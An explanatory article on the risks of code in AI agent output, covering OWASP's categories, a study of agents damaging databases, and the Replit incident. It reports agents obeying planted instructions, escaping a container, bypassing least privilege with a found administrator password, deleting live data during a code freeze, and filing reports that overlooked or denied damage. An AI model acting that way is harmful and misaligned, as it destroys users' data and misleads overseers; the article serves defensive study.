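# Risks of code in AI agent responses: SQL, shell commands, JavaScript and Python

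## How text from an AI agent becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a terminal or a database connection, on its own. Its answers often contain code, such as a database query, a shell command, a script for a web page or a short program. This code is only text until a program runs it, but then it can change records, delete files, send data to another computer or act inside someone's browser session.

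Much of the vocabulary for these risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of the most serious security risks in software. OWASP has one list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), and in December 2025 it released a separate list for agents.

### Languages and interpreters

SQL (Structured Query Language) is the language of relational databases, which keep data in tables, such as one for customers and another for orders. A single SQL statement can look up an order, correct an address or delete a whole table. Shell commands are typed instructions to an operating system. People enter them in a shell, such as Bash on Linux or PowerShell on Windows, to move and delete files, install software and start other programs.

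JavaScript is the programming language of web pages, where it makes menus open and forms respond. A script can also read what the page shows and send requests to the website as the logged-in user. Python is a general-purpose language often used for data analysis and automation. A Python program can open files, use the network and start a shell.

An interpreter is any program that carries out text as instructions. The database engine does this for SQL, the shell for shell commands, usually the browser for JavaScript, and the Python runtime for Python. Computer scientists also use the word more narrowly, in contrast to a compiler, but the broad sense is more useful for discussing risk.

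### From text to effect

In a Linux or macOS shell, the command `mkdir reports` creates a folder named "reports". If a user asks a chatbot how to make this folder, the model might answer with that command. The model generates its answer as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the chat software joins them and displays the result. Displaying the command does not create the folder. If the user ignores it or closes the window, the disk stays as it was.

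Now suppose the same model runs as an agent with a terminal. It produces the same thirteen characters, this time inside a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its input. The software around the model reads the request, applies whatever rules its developers set, and passes the line to a shell. The shell splits the line at the space, finds the program `mkdir` and runs it with "reports" as its input. `mkdir` requests a new folder from the operating system, which creates one if the account has permission to write there. The software returns the outcome, either success or an error message, to the model as text, and the model produces its next step.

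The characters are the same in both cases, and a shell handles them the same way whether a person, a model or a stranger on the internet wrote them. A database engine or a Python runtime would reject the line as a syntax error, and a browser would display it as two ordinary words. *Agent-Generated Code*, a glossary entry by the security firm Zealynx, describes running generated code as a separate decision, often implicit in the design of the surrounding software.

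### Routes to an interpreter

Code from a model gets run in three ways. The agent runs it through a tool call, an application passes it on automatically, or a person copies it and runs it by hand.

The model decides what a tool call contains and when to make it, and it receives the result before continuing. One user request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, as Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, so an early error can affect many later steps.

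A model's output can become an action without an agent if an application passes it on automatically. For example, a company may put a chat box in front of its database, have a model translate each question into SQL, and send the result straight to the database engine. The model only supplies the text, and the programmers decided in advance that it would run. A web page that displays model output can also run code by accident, because browsers normally run scripts they find in a page.

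Even a short piece of an agent's output can carry code into another system. The developer Will Velida built a chat agent for personal health data that has no shell or code interpreter, only twelve tools that read records. The model still fills in the tools' inputs, such as a date. Velida explains in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* that the software therefore tests each date and returns an error for anything that is not one, so that stray code in that field never reaches another system.

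When a person copies code from an agent's response and executes it, the interpreter usually runs on their own machine with their permissions. Restrictions on the agent's tools have no effect, because the agent doesn't run the code.

On any of these routes, the code may be generated or surfaced. Generated code is code the model wrote for the task. Surfaced code is code the agent found, in documentation or a web page for example, and repeated in its answer. Interpreters run both the same way, but the two kinds of code go wrong for different reasons. Generated code may rest on a misunderstanding of the task. Surfaced code was written by someone else for another purpose. A sample in a manual may wipe a test database before refilling it, which makes sense there but would destroy data on a live system, and a malicious page may include a command that harms whoever runs it. Even a model that programs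 well can repeat either one. Some code is a mix of generated and surfaced, as when an agent takes a published example and changes a file name or two.

### What to ask of each case

The harm a piece of code can do depends on what interprets it, whose permissions it runs with, who checks it before it runs, and whether anyone can undo its effects.

What code can do depends on the interpreter that runs it. A script in a browser can act on the open website but normally cannot access the computer's files. A shell can access nearly everything its user account can. Developers can narrow this range by running the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code can reach.

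An agent's rights determine what its output can do, and those rights often belong to someone other than the person who typed the request. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists conditions that make output-handling flaws worse, including an application that gives the model more privileges than its end users should have. A customer without permission to delete a table can then do it by asking the model. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an account only the rights its task needs. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth argued to ReversingLabs that permissions are a more reliable basis for security because they can be exact even when the model's behaviour is probabilistic.

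A person can check an agent's action through an approval prompt, which asks them to confirm the action before the agent takes it. Software can check it against a denylist, a list of patterns that a filter blocks. Either check has little time to work, because an agent may write its code moments before the code runs. In the same article, Larry Maccherone, founder of the firm Lumenize, contrasted this with traditional software, which is fixed, so reviewers can scan and approve it. Nobody can approve behaviour that does not exist yet, and Maccherone would rather have systems that detect failures quickly and adapt than more checks before the agent acts. That seems right for errors that do little harm, but detecting a deletion afterwards is too late if there is no backup.

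The harm a command can do depends largely on whether its effect can be reversed. An empty folder is easy to recreate after it is deleted. A destructive command, which deletes or overwrites data or systems, may be reversible only by restoring a backup, if one exists. The same command can be a nuisance in staging, the copy of a system kept for testing, and a disaster in production, the live system that customers use. Disclosure is even harder to reverse, because restoring a backup does not retrieve data that has already left the system.

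One OWASP scenario combines all of this. An application lets users create SQL queries through a chat feature, and a user requests one that deletes every table. If nothing checks the query first, the database engine runs it and deletes the tables. The application's account evidently has permission to do this, and recovery depends on a backup.

### Causes of harm

The same deletion can begin with an honest mistake by the model, with prompt injection, or with deliberate deception of the user.

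An agent can write harmful code by mistake, without anyone intending harm. OWASP calls many of these mistakes misinformation, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises as wrong or unsupported output that looks credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent's action. In code, the mistake may be a wrong table name, a misjudged file path or a package hallucination, in which a model recommends a software library that does not exist. OWASP warns that such a recommendation can lead developers to download malware, so attackers can exploit an honest mistake. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database, and OWASP's contributors file the incident under "rogue agents" although their account involves no outside attacker.

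Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads that gets the model to follow an outsider's instructions. OWASP's wider definition also includes a user's own prompts when they change the model's behaviour in unintended ways. Prompt injection works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on together in the context window, which holds all the text the model has before it. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that nothing reliably separates the two, so each defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. In an attack on a coding assistant, the attacker plants instructions in a public data source, a user gives that data to the assistant, and the assistant follows the instructions. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, this can put malicious code in the user's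 project or lead the user to run a backdoor, which gives the attacker hidden access.

Deliberate deception targets the person. ClickFix scams, for example, persuade people to paste a harmful command into their own computer. OWASP's list for agents has a related entry, "human-agent trust exploitation", in which attackers use people's excessive trust in an agent's output. In an example from the slides *Agentic Security* (2026) by John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads work on that list, an attacker corrupts an entry in an assistant's memory, the assistant reports that a fraudulent payment has passed its policy checks, and a finance employee approves it. A model that wrongly reports success with no attacker involved also misleads its user, but that belongs with the other mistakes.

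The choice of remedy depends on the cause. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but it does not stop someone from planting hostile text in a web page. An approval prompt may catch both mistakes and injections, but a deceiver tries to get past it. Tight permissions limit the damage whatever the cause.

### OWASP's definitions

OWASP defines improper output handling as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it reaches other components and systems. Sanitization means removing or neutralizing anything the receiving program might wrongly execute. According to OWASP, people can steer a model's output through their prompts, so an application that forwards the output unchecked gives them indirect access to the systems behind the application.

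The consequences depend on the interpreter. Output that goes directly into a shell, or into a function that runs text as code, can let an outsider run code on someone else's machine (remote code execution). Output that a browser interprets can let someone else's script run in a user's browser with the rights of the site being visited (cross-site scripting, or XSS). Unprotected SQL can let input change what a query does (SQL injection).

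OWASP advises treating the model like any other user and checking everything it returns before trusting it. For databases, it recommends parameterized queries, in which programmers fix the query's structure and supply the values separately so that the database never executes a value as an instruction. This works for an application that needs only a value from the model, such as a name or a date. It does not protect the chat feature in the deletion scenario, because there the model writes the entire statement, including the harmful instruction.

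"Unexpected code execution" (ASI05) is the fifth entry in the OWASP list for agents, which OWASP (2025) describes as a guide to the most critical risks in systems that plan, act and make decisions across complex workflows. In Sotiropoulos's slides, where the summary of the list is still labeled "Release Candidate", ASI05 covers unsafe code generation, shell execution and deserialization triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs. (Deserialization turns stored data back into working program objects, and tampered data can run code in the process.) The slides then give a broader explanation, that agents generate or run unsafe code as part of a task and may do so without strong validation. That explanation could include an honest mistake, as could the one-line version in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), which mentions missing isolation and review but no attacker.

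The example in the slides is an attack on Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. During a routine task, the agent opened a web page that an attacker controlled. The page contained instructions to download and run a script, and the agent followed them. The script ran inside a container, a kind of sandbox, then exploited configuration errors to break out and run on the host computer.

ASI05 builds on an older entry, improper output handling. Velida quotes OWASP's guidelines for ASI05, which start with the older entry's precautions and add some for agents: avoiding `eval` (a function that runs any text as code) in production, validating code before running it, and requiring human approval for runs with elevated rights. Improper output handling is a fault in the software that receives the text, while ASI05 concerns code that runs when it should not, especially code that takes over the machine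 it runs on.

Neither definition covers every kind of harmful code. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker gets an agent to delete valid records with a tool it has permission to use, which OWASP lists separately as "tool misuse". A person who pastes a bad command into a terminal doesn't fit either definition well, because no software passed the command on and no agent ran it.

### Component or actor

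Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, describes the scope of two OWASP lists. The 2026 list for LLM applications covers a model that is a component inside an application. The agent list applies once the model can call tools, keeps information from one session to the next, and can cause effects in other systems. OWASP wants developers to use both lists for a model of that kind, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. In an OWASP announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said AI is moving from generating content to acting autonomously. He said security should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should put enforceable controls around what it can reach and do.

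The model that writes the folder command can be a component or an actor. If a program requests a command from the model and the program's own code always sends the answer to a shell, the model is a component. If the model opens the terminal, reads an error message and tries a different location, it is an actor. The difference is whether the program's code or the model determines the next step, which is a poor guide to the size of the damage. In OWASP's deletion scenario, a component is enough to delete every table in one step. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from another security vendor, suggests sorting systems by capability instead of by list, based on whether each system can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. A single product can be both, as when a coding assistant acts as a component by suggesting a line in an editor, then becomes an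 actor by running that line in the terminal.

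## Generated SQL and what decides the damage in a database

In text-to-SQL, a model uses a description of a database's tables to turn a user's question into a query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the example "How many orders were placed in 2023?", which becomes a query that counts the rows dated 2023 in an orders table. The best published result it cites on BIRD, a standard set of such questions about real databases, was 81.67% correct.

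An agent usually runs the queries it writes. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from JPMorganChase that runs each draft on the database and uses the result or error message to write the next one. A bad draft gives a wrong answer or wastes computing time if the queries can only read data, but it can destroy data if they can also write.

### Statements that read, change and remove data

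`SELECT` reads data from a table. `INSERT` adds rows, `UPDATE` changes values in existing rows, and `DELETE` removes rows. `TRUNCATE` empties a whole table in one step, and `DROP` removes the table itself. `ALTER` changes a table's structure, which can also destroy data, for example when it removes a column.

Database administrators separate statements that change the contents of tables (`INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`) from those that define the tables (`CREATE`, `ALTER`, `DROP`). Permissions often follow this division, so an account may be allowed to delete every row of a table but not to drop the table.

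An `UPDATE` or `DELETE` normally has a `WHERE` clause, a condition that selects the rows to act on, but the clause is optional. According to PostgreSQL's reference page *DELETE*, a `DELETE` without one removes all rows and leaves "a valid, but empty table". PostgreSQL does not treat this as an error, because someone may want to empty the table.

### A thousand orders

Suppose a shop has a table of 1,000 orders, and 40 of them are tests that its programmers placed. A column named `is_test` marks them. Someone asks an agent to clear out the test orders, and the agent runs this:

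```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE is_test = true;
```

The database removes 40 rows and keeps 960. If the agent leaves out the condition, the statement becomes:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders;
```

Now the database removes all 1,000 rows. Both statements are valid and succeed. The only sign of trouble is the number of deleted rows in the database's reply, which an agent may not compare with the number it expected.

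A wrong condition can be harder to notice than a missing one. If the agent sees that the test orders have a total of zero and deletes every order with that total, it will also delete any real orders paid in full by voucher. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MongoBench* that the usual tests of database agents miss this problem, because they check whether a query is valid and whether the final answer is right, but not whether the agent knows what the query will do before it runs. Their benchmark gives a model a few documents (MongoDB's counterpart of rows) and a filter, and the model must name exactly the documents that match. An agent can also check beforehand by running a `SELECT` that counts the rows under the same condition, which would return 40, or 1,000, and change nothing.

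The same mistake does less harm inside a transaction, which is a group of statements that the database makes permanent together (a commit) or discards together (a rollback). If the agent opens a transaction, deletes all 1,000 orders, checks the count and rolls back, the table has 1,000 orders again. This only helps if the agent, or a program around it, detects the mistake before the commit. Many database tools commit each statement automatically by default.

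Under a read-only account, the database rejects the delete and all 1,000 orders stay. It would also reject the correct delete, so someone with more rights has to remove the 40 test orders.

If the database has a backup, an administrator can restore the deleted orders that existed when the backup was made. If 30 of the 1,000 orders arrived this morning, last night's backup holds only 970, and restoring it alone loses those 30. Many databases can also keep a log of every change since the backup. The administrator can replay that log up to the moment before the delete and recover all 1,000 orders.

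### The same mistakes on four engines

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tests whether the damage depends on the model, on a guard in front of the database, or on the database engine. The study starts from the loss of production databases at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. Those deletions went through deployment tools and cloud interfaces, whereas the study covers statements that reach the engine itself. The team registered its hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data.

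The first part of the study used a script, not a model, to apply 22 mistakes to four relational databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The mistakes included dropping a table, deleting or changing every row, a schema change that fails halfway, and a staging cleanup that runs on production. Each mistake ran under up to five permission set-ups, with and without a prepared backup, which made 792 combinations. The database belonged to an invented shop, and the researchers marked every fiftieth production row as protected. They counted a loss as permanent if any protected row was still missing or altered after they tried whatever undo the database engine offered.

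With the default account and no backup, almost every mistake that touched the data was permanent. PostgreSQL permanently lost protected rows in 17 of the 21 mistakes that applied to it, MySQL and MariaDB in 18 of 21, and SQLite in 15 of 17. Kaya and colleagues had predicted that the engines would differ on at least 30% of the mistakes, but they differed on only one, a `DROP` inside a transaction that the script then rolled back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before they drop a table, so the rollback could not restore it. A rolled-back `DELETE` was harmless on all four.

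With backups, no protected rows were permanently lost on any engine. The researchers followed each vendor's documented minimum, which was a copy of the data plus a change log where the engine has one. The recipes work, but a real shop should expect a worse result, because the script took the backup just after loading the data and no genuine orders arrived between the backup and the mistake. SQLite has no log to replay, so restoring a copy would lose every order placed since the copy was made. One scripted mistake created a superuser, an account with every right. On MySQL and MariaDB that account survived the recovery because the backup covered only the application's databases, while PostgreSQL's restore removed it.

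The script also compared two ways of blocking a mistake, a least-privilege account and a denylist. The least-privilege account could read, add, change and delete rows, but could not drop, truncate or alter tables. The denylist checked statements sent to an account with full rights and rejected, for example, any `UPDATE` with no `WHERE` clause. SQLite has no user accounts, so this comparison covers the other three engines, which together had 53 cases of permanent loss to prevent.

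| Type of mistake | Cases | Least privilege prevented | Denylist prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mass delete | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Mass update | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Schema change | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Drop with a found administrator password | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Staging cleanup run on production | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Statement written to evade the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 |
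| Drop inside a transaction | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The denylist prevented 38 of the 53 losses, least privilege prevented 29, and the two together prevented 41. A simpler denylist that only matched keywords prevented 29. The full denylist's result is weak evidence for denylists, because Kaya and colleagues wrote its rules and the mistakes in the same week, and a filter will do well against mistakes its writers had in mind.

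The least-privilege account would have run the shop's unconditional delete, because it needs the right to delete rows to remove test orders. Neither protection stopped the staging cleanup, because its statements were ordinary, the account was allowed to run them, and the only mistake was running them on production.

### Agents making their own mistakes

In the second part, Kaya and colleagues had live agents work on the shop's data. They used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all on one laptop. Five had between 4 and 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). The sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time. The agent had at most 15 turns, in which it could run statements, list the objects in the database and file a final report.

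Many tasks contained a hazard that the request did not mention. One task was to clear junk from staging so that testers could start fresh. Another was to reduce usage on a disk reported to be 95% full. A third was to summarize recent support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction to delete all cancelled orders. Other tasks were plain controls, such as marking one order as shipped.

The agents worked on nine engines, several of which do not use SQL. MongoDB and OpenSearch store documents, Valkey stores values under keys, and Kafka stores streams of messages in "topics". The full run had 9,468 trials, and nobody had prepared a backup in any of them. The main comparison used four of the models and gave each engine 432 trials per type of account. The table shows the share of those trials that ended in permanent loss. The "Original rows" figures leave out trials in which the agent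 destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table.

| Engine | Default account, any protected rows | Default account, original rows | Least privilege, any protected rows | Least privilege, original rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
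| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | 6.3% | no accounts | no accounts |

Agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of the 432 trials with Cassandra's default account, about as often as on MySQL. But Cassandra takes a snapshot before every `TRUNCATE` and `DROP` by default, and restoring the snapshots undid all 62 losses. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes, and recovering tables in that time cut its loss rate from 15.7% to 3.9%. The researchers added the recovery procedure after seeing the first results and tested it within seconds of each mistake. The lower ClickHouse rate therefore does not apply when a dropped table is noticed after the eight minutes have passed.

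The model mattered about as much as the engine. With the default account, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials across the four main models. Model size made no clear difference in a smaller comparison, where the 4-billion-parameter model caused permanent loss in 12.0% of trials and the 35-billion-parameter model in 12.7%. Kaya and colleagues note that results on SABER, a benchmark for coding agents, also varied little with size.

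In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the default account, the agent destroyed only the spare copy of the orders table. These losses were less serious because the orders themselves survived, though a company that relied on the copy as its backup would still have a problem. Most of them came from a task that listed the tables the application uses and told the agent to "remove anything else". The copy was not on the list, so the agent was following instructions when it deleted it.

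Two choices in the test set-up also raised the figures. MySQL keeps a change log by default, but the researchers loaded the data with logging off and deleted the log before each trial, so it could not be used to recover data. An administrator might recover more on a real server with its whole log intact. On Valkey, production data was in the database that every connection opens by default. In 23 trials, an agent emptied production instead of staging because it did not switch databases first.

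Some of the lower rates may reflect the models' incompetence more than their safety. With the default account, they completed only 8% to 26% of the control tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, often because they sent SQL or other syntax that the interface didn't accept. On the hazardous tasks, they still caused permanent loss in 19% of trials on Valkey, close to the 20% on PostgreSQL. A model can empty a whole database with one short command, without knowing what is in it.

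The percentages are also less precise than expected from 432 trials, because each engine had only twelve kinds of task and repeats of a task nearly always ended the same way. When the researchers allowed for repeats, the plausible range for MySQL's 15.3% was 7% to 25%.

### Where least privilege helped

Least privilege lowered the overall rate on six of the eight engines that have accounts. On Valkey and Kafka, it also eliminated the loss of original rows, because the restricted accounts could no longer do what had caused most of it, such as emptying a database or deleting a topic.

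Least privilege hardly changed the loss of original rows on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, where the account could still delete or alter individual rows, and agents did so. When PostgreSQL blocked an agent from truncating or dropping a table in the disk-space task, the agent went on to delete rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials. This happened in 8 of 36 trials on MySQL. Under the default account, between a third and a little over half of the original-row losses on these four engines came from the planted support note, which contained a request for a deletion that the least-privilege account could also perform.

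Least privilege lowered success on the control tasks by at most nine percentage points on any engine, although on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey success was already too low for a drop to show. Agents' behavior after a refusal was a bigger problem. In one task the account lacked permission to remove an unused staging table, and in 127 of 288 trials the agent tried to log in under another name, such as "admin" or "root". Every engine rejected these attempts.

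Some agents got around least privilege by logging in with an administrator's name and password, which the researchers had stored in an application table. In the 4,032 least-privilege trials, agents encountered the password in 106 and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the user had asked for a schema change that the agent's own account could not make. Two of the 24 ended in permanent loss. The database engines enforced their permissions correctly throughout.

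### Reports of the damage

Users need to know about damage before they can repair it, but agents do not always report it. Kaya and colleagues compared agents' final reports with the actual state of the database in 739 trials that had caused damage. In 123 of them the agent filed no report, nearly always because it had used up its turns. At least 26 of the other 616 reports overlooked or denied the change. At least one damaging trial in five therefore left the user without a usable account of what had happened. The true share may be higher, because the researchers reread only the reports that their scoring program had flagged. They advise operators to compare the database before and after the agent runs instead of relying on its report.

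Three of the study's seven hypotheses met their decision rules, but none is a strong result. The first, that backups reduce permanent loss, was almost certain to hold given how the test worked. The second, that least privilege beats the denylist for some types of mistake, held for schema changes, which the least-privilege account could not make by definition. The third was that attempts at damage vary more between engines than between models. On the original measure, the variation between engines was about four times that between models, but this measure counted deletions that the tasks had asked for and missed some kinds of update. With the missed updates added and only the hazardous tasks counted, the ratio fell to 1.9, with a margin of error that includes no difference.

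The researchers develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and also sell a commercial product. LibreDB's connector for agents relies on the engine's read-only mode, so they had some interest in a result that favoured permissions over filters. They disclosed this in advance and published their code and every trial record. No independent person checked the scoring. I trust the findings about mechanisms, such as what a rollback restores on each engine, more than the exact percentages.

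### Stronger models

The agents in that study were far weaker than the models companies now connect to their databases. Evidence on stronger models comes from studies of other questions.

In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) tested how documentation helps models answer questions about payments data. Four models each answered 401 questions under four set-ups, producing 6,416 transcripts, and Ye counted every statement in which a model tried to change the database. The questions called only for analysis, so none required a change. In two set-ups, the model had an unrestricted SQL tool. In the other two, the prompt listed forbidden operations and a checker was in place to reject them.

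With the unrestricted tool, the models submitted 166 statements that would change the database, in 26 of about 3,200 transcripts. Two cheaper models, GLM-5.3-flash and DeepSeek-v4-flash, submitted 144 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 submitted the other 22, on two questions, and GPT-5.6 submitted none. When the prompt included the rules, no model attempted a change.

Most of these attempts were unlike the deletions in the shop. All of GLM's came from creating temporary tables to hold intermediate results. GPT-5.6 more often kept such results inside a single query, so it did not need to write to the database. In two cases, a model altered the database. DeepSeek created a temporary table, which vanished because the tool opened a new connection for every call. It identified the cause and created permanent tables instead. Sonnet 5 also resorted to permanent tables, and both models still got their answers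 wrong. Ye sees this as a capable agent working around an obstacle through individually reasonable steps, not as an attack.

The drop from 166 attempts to none suggests that stated rules help, but the runs with rules also had different tools and instructions to look up definitions first. Either could have reduced the need for scratch tables. The checker never had to reject a write, so the runs didn't test whether it would stop a model that ignored the rules. GPT-5.6's clean record comes from questions that gave it no reason to delete anything.

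Repairing a faulty database is a better test, because the agent usually has to change something. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) tested six systems built directly on general-purpose models and two specialised database agents that used GPT-5.5 on 106 faults in running PostgreSQL databases. Across 848 runs, the systems reached the right diagnosis in 32.7%, fixed the problem in 19.6%, and earned a "Safe Pass" in only 12.4%. The best system's Safe Pass rate was 17.9%, compared with 93.4% for a human database administrator. Judging by the name, a Safe Pass is a fix that also met the benchmark's safety constraints. If so, more than a third of the successful fixes violated at least one constraint.

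Those results date from July 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer repair benchmark with 454 test cases, still reports limits in the agents it tested. Neither benchmark measures how often an agent destroys data, and none of this work measures how often a frontier model with write access would do so. A low Safe Pass rate shows that an agent is a poor choice for unsupervised repairs, but a failed repair may leave every row intact.

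### Read-only connections, filters and instructions

Someone who wants an agent to answer questions without changing any data can tell it not to write to the database, filter its SQL statements, or have the database reject writes. The instruction influences the model before it generates a statement, the filter examines the statement's text, and the database checks permissions when it executes the statement.

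*SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes a system that turns questions into PostgreSQL queries, runs them on a live database and has a model repair those that fail, for up to five rounds in the full version. The software sets each connection to read-only as soon as it opens, so the database rejects any `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` or `DROP` the model generates. Ijaz calls this "strictly more reliable" than guardrails in the prompt alone, and the reasoning is sound, since the rejection does not depend on why the model generated the statement or how it was phrased. A database account with only read rights is more reliable still, because those rights apply to every connection the account opens, whereas a programmer can forget to set a new connection to read-only.

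A keyword filter checks only the text of a SQL statement, which is an unreliable guide to what the statement will do. SQL allows many ways to write the same operation, and every database engine adds its own, so a list of forbidden patterns is never complete. The text also doesn't show which rows a statement will affect. A delete that matches 40 test orders and one that matches 1,000 real ones may differ only in a column name. Filters can also block harmless statements. One that blocks the word "delete" will block a search for customers who asked the shop to delete their accounts.

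The checker in Ye's study avoids some of this by parsing each statement, which means working out its grammatical structure instead of searching for words. A parser can distinguish a delete command from the word "delete" in a customer's message. But the parser is separate from the database engine, and the check can fail wherever the two interpret a statement differently.

Instructions are easy to add and often work, but they can't force an agent to comply. In one of the tasks from Kaya and colleagues, the user announced a code freeze, told the agent to change nothing and asked for the number of cancelled orders. None of the 324 trials with the default account lost protected rows, although an agent asked for a count has little reason to write to the database. The Replit agent, however, deleted its production database during a declared code freeze. Text from an outsider can also influence an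 agent as much as the user's instructions do. On the four engines that use SQL most directly (PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse), agents that read the planted support note obeyed it in 35% to 48% of trials.

A read-only connection prevents an agent from changing data but not from revealing it. An agent that can read every customer's address can reveal those addresses, along with any administrator's password stored in a readable table. Ijaz's system returns at most 50 rows per query by default, which limits the size of each result but not who may see it. Administrators can also limit the agent's database account to the tables, or even the columns, that its task requires. Database permissions apply only within the database, so an application that also runs model-written Python needs separate limits on that code.

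Some agents have to write to the database. For the shop, an administrator could leave the agent's account read-only and add a stored procedure, a routine kept inside the database, that deletes only test orders. The programmers would fix the delete condition in advance, so the agent could decide when to run the procedure but could not extend the deletion to real orders. This takes more work than giving the agent a general account, and it suits only tasks that someone has foreseen.

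For everything else, the shop needs a backup that the agent can't reach. In the study from Kaya and colleagues, the spare copy of the orders table was stored beside the original under the same account. Agents deleted it to free disk space or, when tidying up, because nobody had told them to keep it. A copy in a separate system under a different account would have survived both tasks.

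## Production databases deleted through deployment tools and cloud commands

A read-only database account stops an agent from deleting orders with SQL, but an agent that can also use the company's cloud account could still delete the server that holds the database. Coding agents wiped live databases in four widely reported incidents between July 2025 and July 2026. In at least three of them, the agent wrote no `DELETE` or `DROP` statement and instead ran one short command that caused another program to delete the data.

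### How one command removes a database

A migration tool changes a database's structure to match an application's code. When a programmer adds a phone number to the customer records in the code, the tool writes and runs the SQL that adds the column. Some of its commands also remove whatever is no longer in the code, along with the data inside. Will Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) traces most data loss caused by agents to a handful of such commands. Madden, who writes for the company behind the migration tool Prisma, names Prisma's own `prisma migrate reset` as historically the worst. The command wipes a database so that a developer can start again, and older versions of Prisma suggested it whenever a database got into a state they couldn't handle.

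An infrastructure tool such as Terraform creates servers, networks and databases at a cloud provider from a written description and records them in a state file. `terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` removes everything in the state file, including any databases.

Cloud providers also accept commands directly through an API, an interface for programs. A hosted database stores its data on a volume, which works like a hard disk, and a single API request can delete the volume.

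A database's own permissions don't protect it from deletion through Terraform or a cloud API, because neither logs in to the database. The cloud provider removes the machine or disk directly, so only the cloud account's permissions matter. A migration tool does log in, so the database engine checks its permissions, but its normal work requires creating, altering and dropping tables, so developers often give it an account that can drop everything.

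### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He spent nine days building an app with the agent of Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it. According to SaaStr, the app's database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. When database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data.

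The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts, so the full sequence of events is not public. SaaStr's account does not name the command that deleted the data. Analytics India Magazine reported that the agent acknowledged in its logs that it had broken a rule to show all proposed changes before making them.

The agent needed no special access to reach the live data because Replit apps at that time used one database for development and live use. Every experiment therefore ran on the real records. SaaStr accepts some blame for never considering that development and live use might share a database. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the platform could not enforce it.

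The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Early coverage, including Analytics India Magazine's, repeated this as fact. But the rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation described the rollback feature, including its ability to reverse database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin considered both explanations, according to Fortune (2025). An agent that was guessing could have made the same statement.

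Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. Within days, Replit began separating development databases from production ones, and the feature was in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* appeared. The company also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation, and announced a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but said a true code freeze was still impossible to enforce.

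The Stack doubted that the app counted as "production", describing it as a pet project built quickly to test Replit. Losing a demo is far less serious than losing a company's customer records, but the agent would have had the same access if the app had belonged to a real business.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses. The club's founder, Alexey Grigorev, gives an hour-by-hour account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

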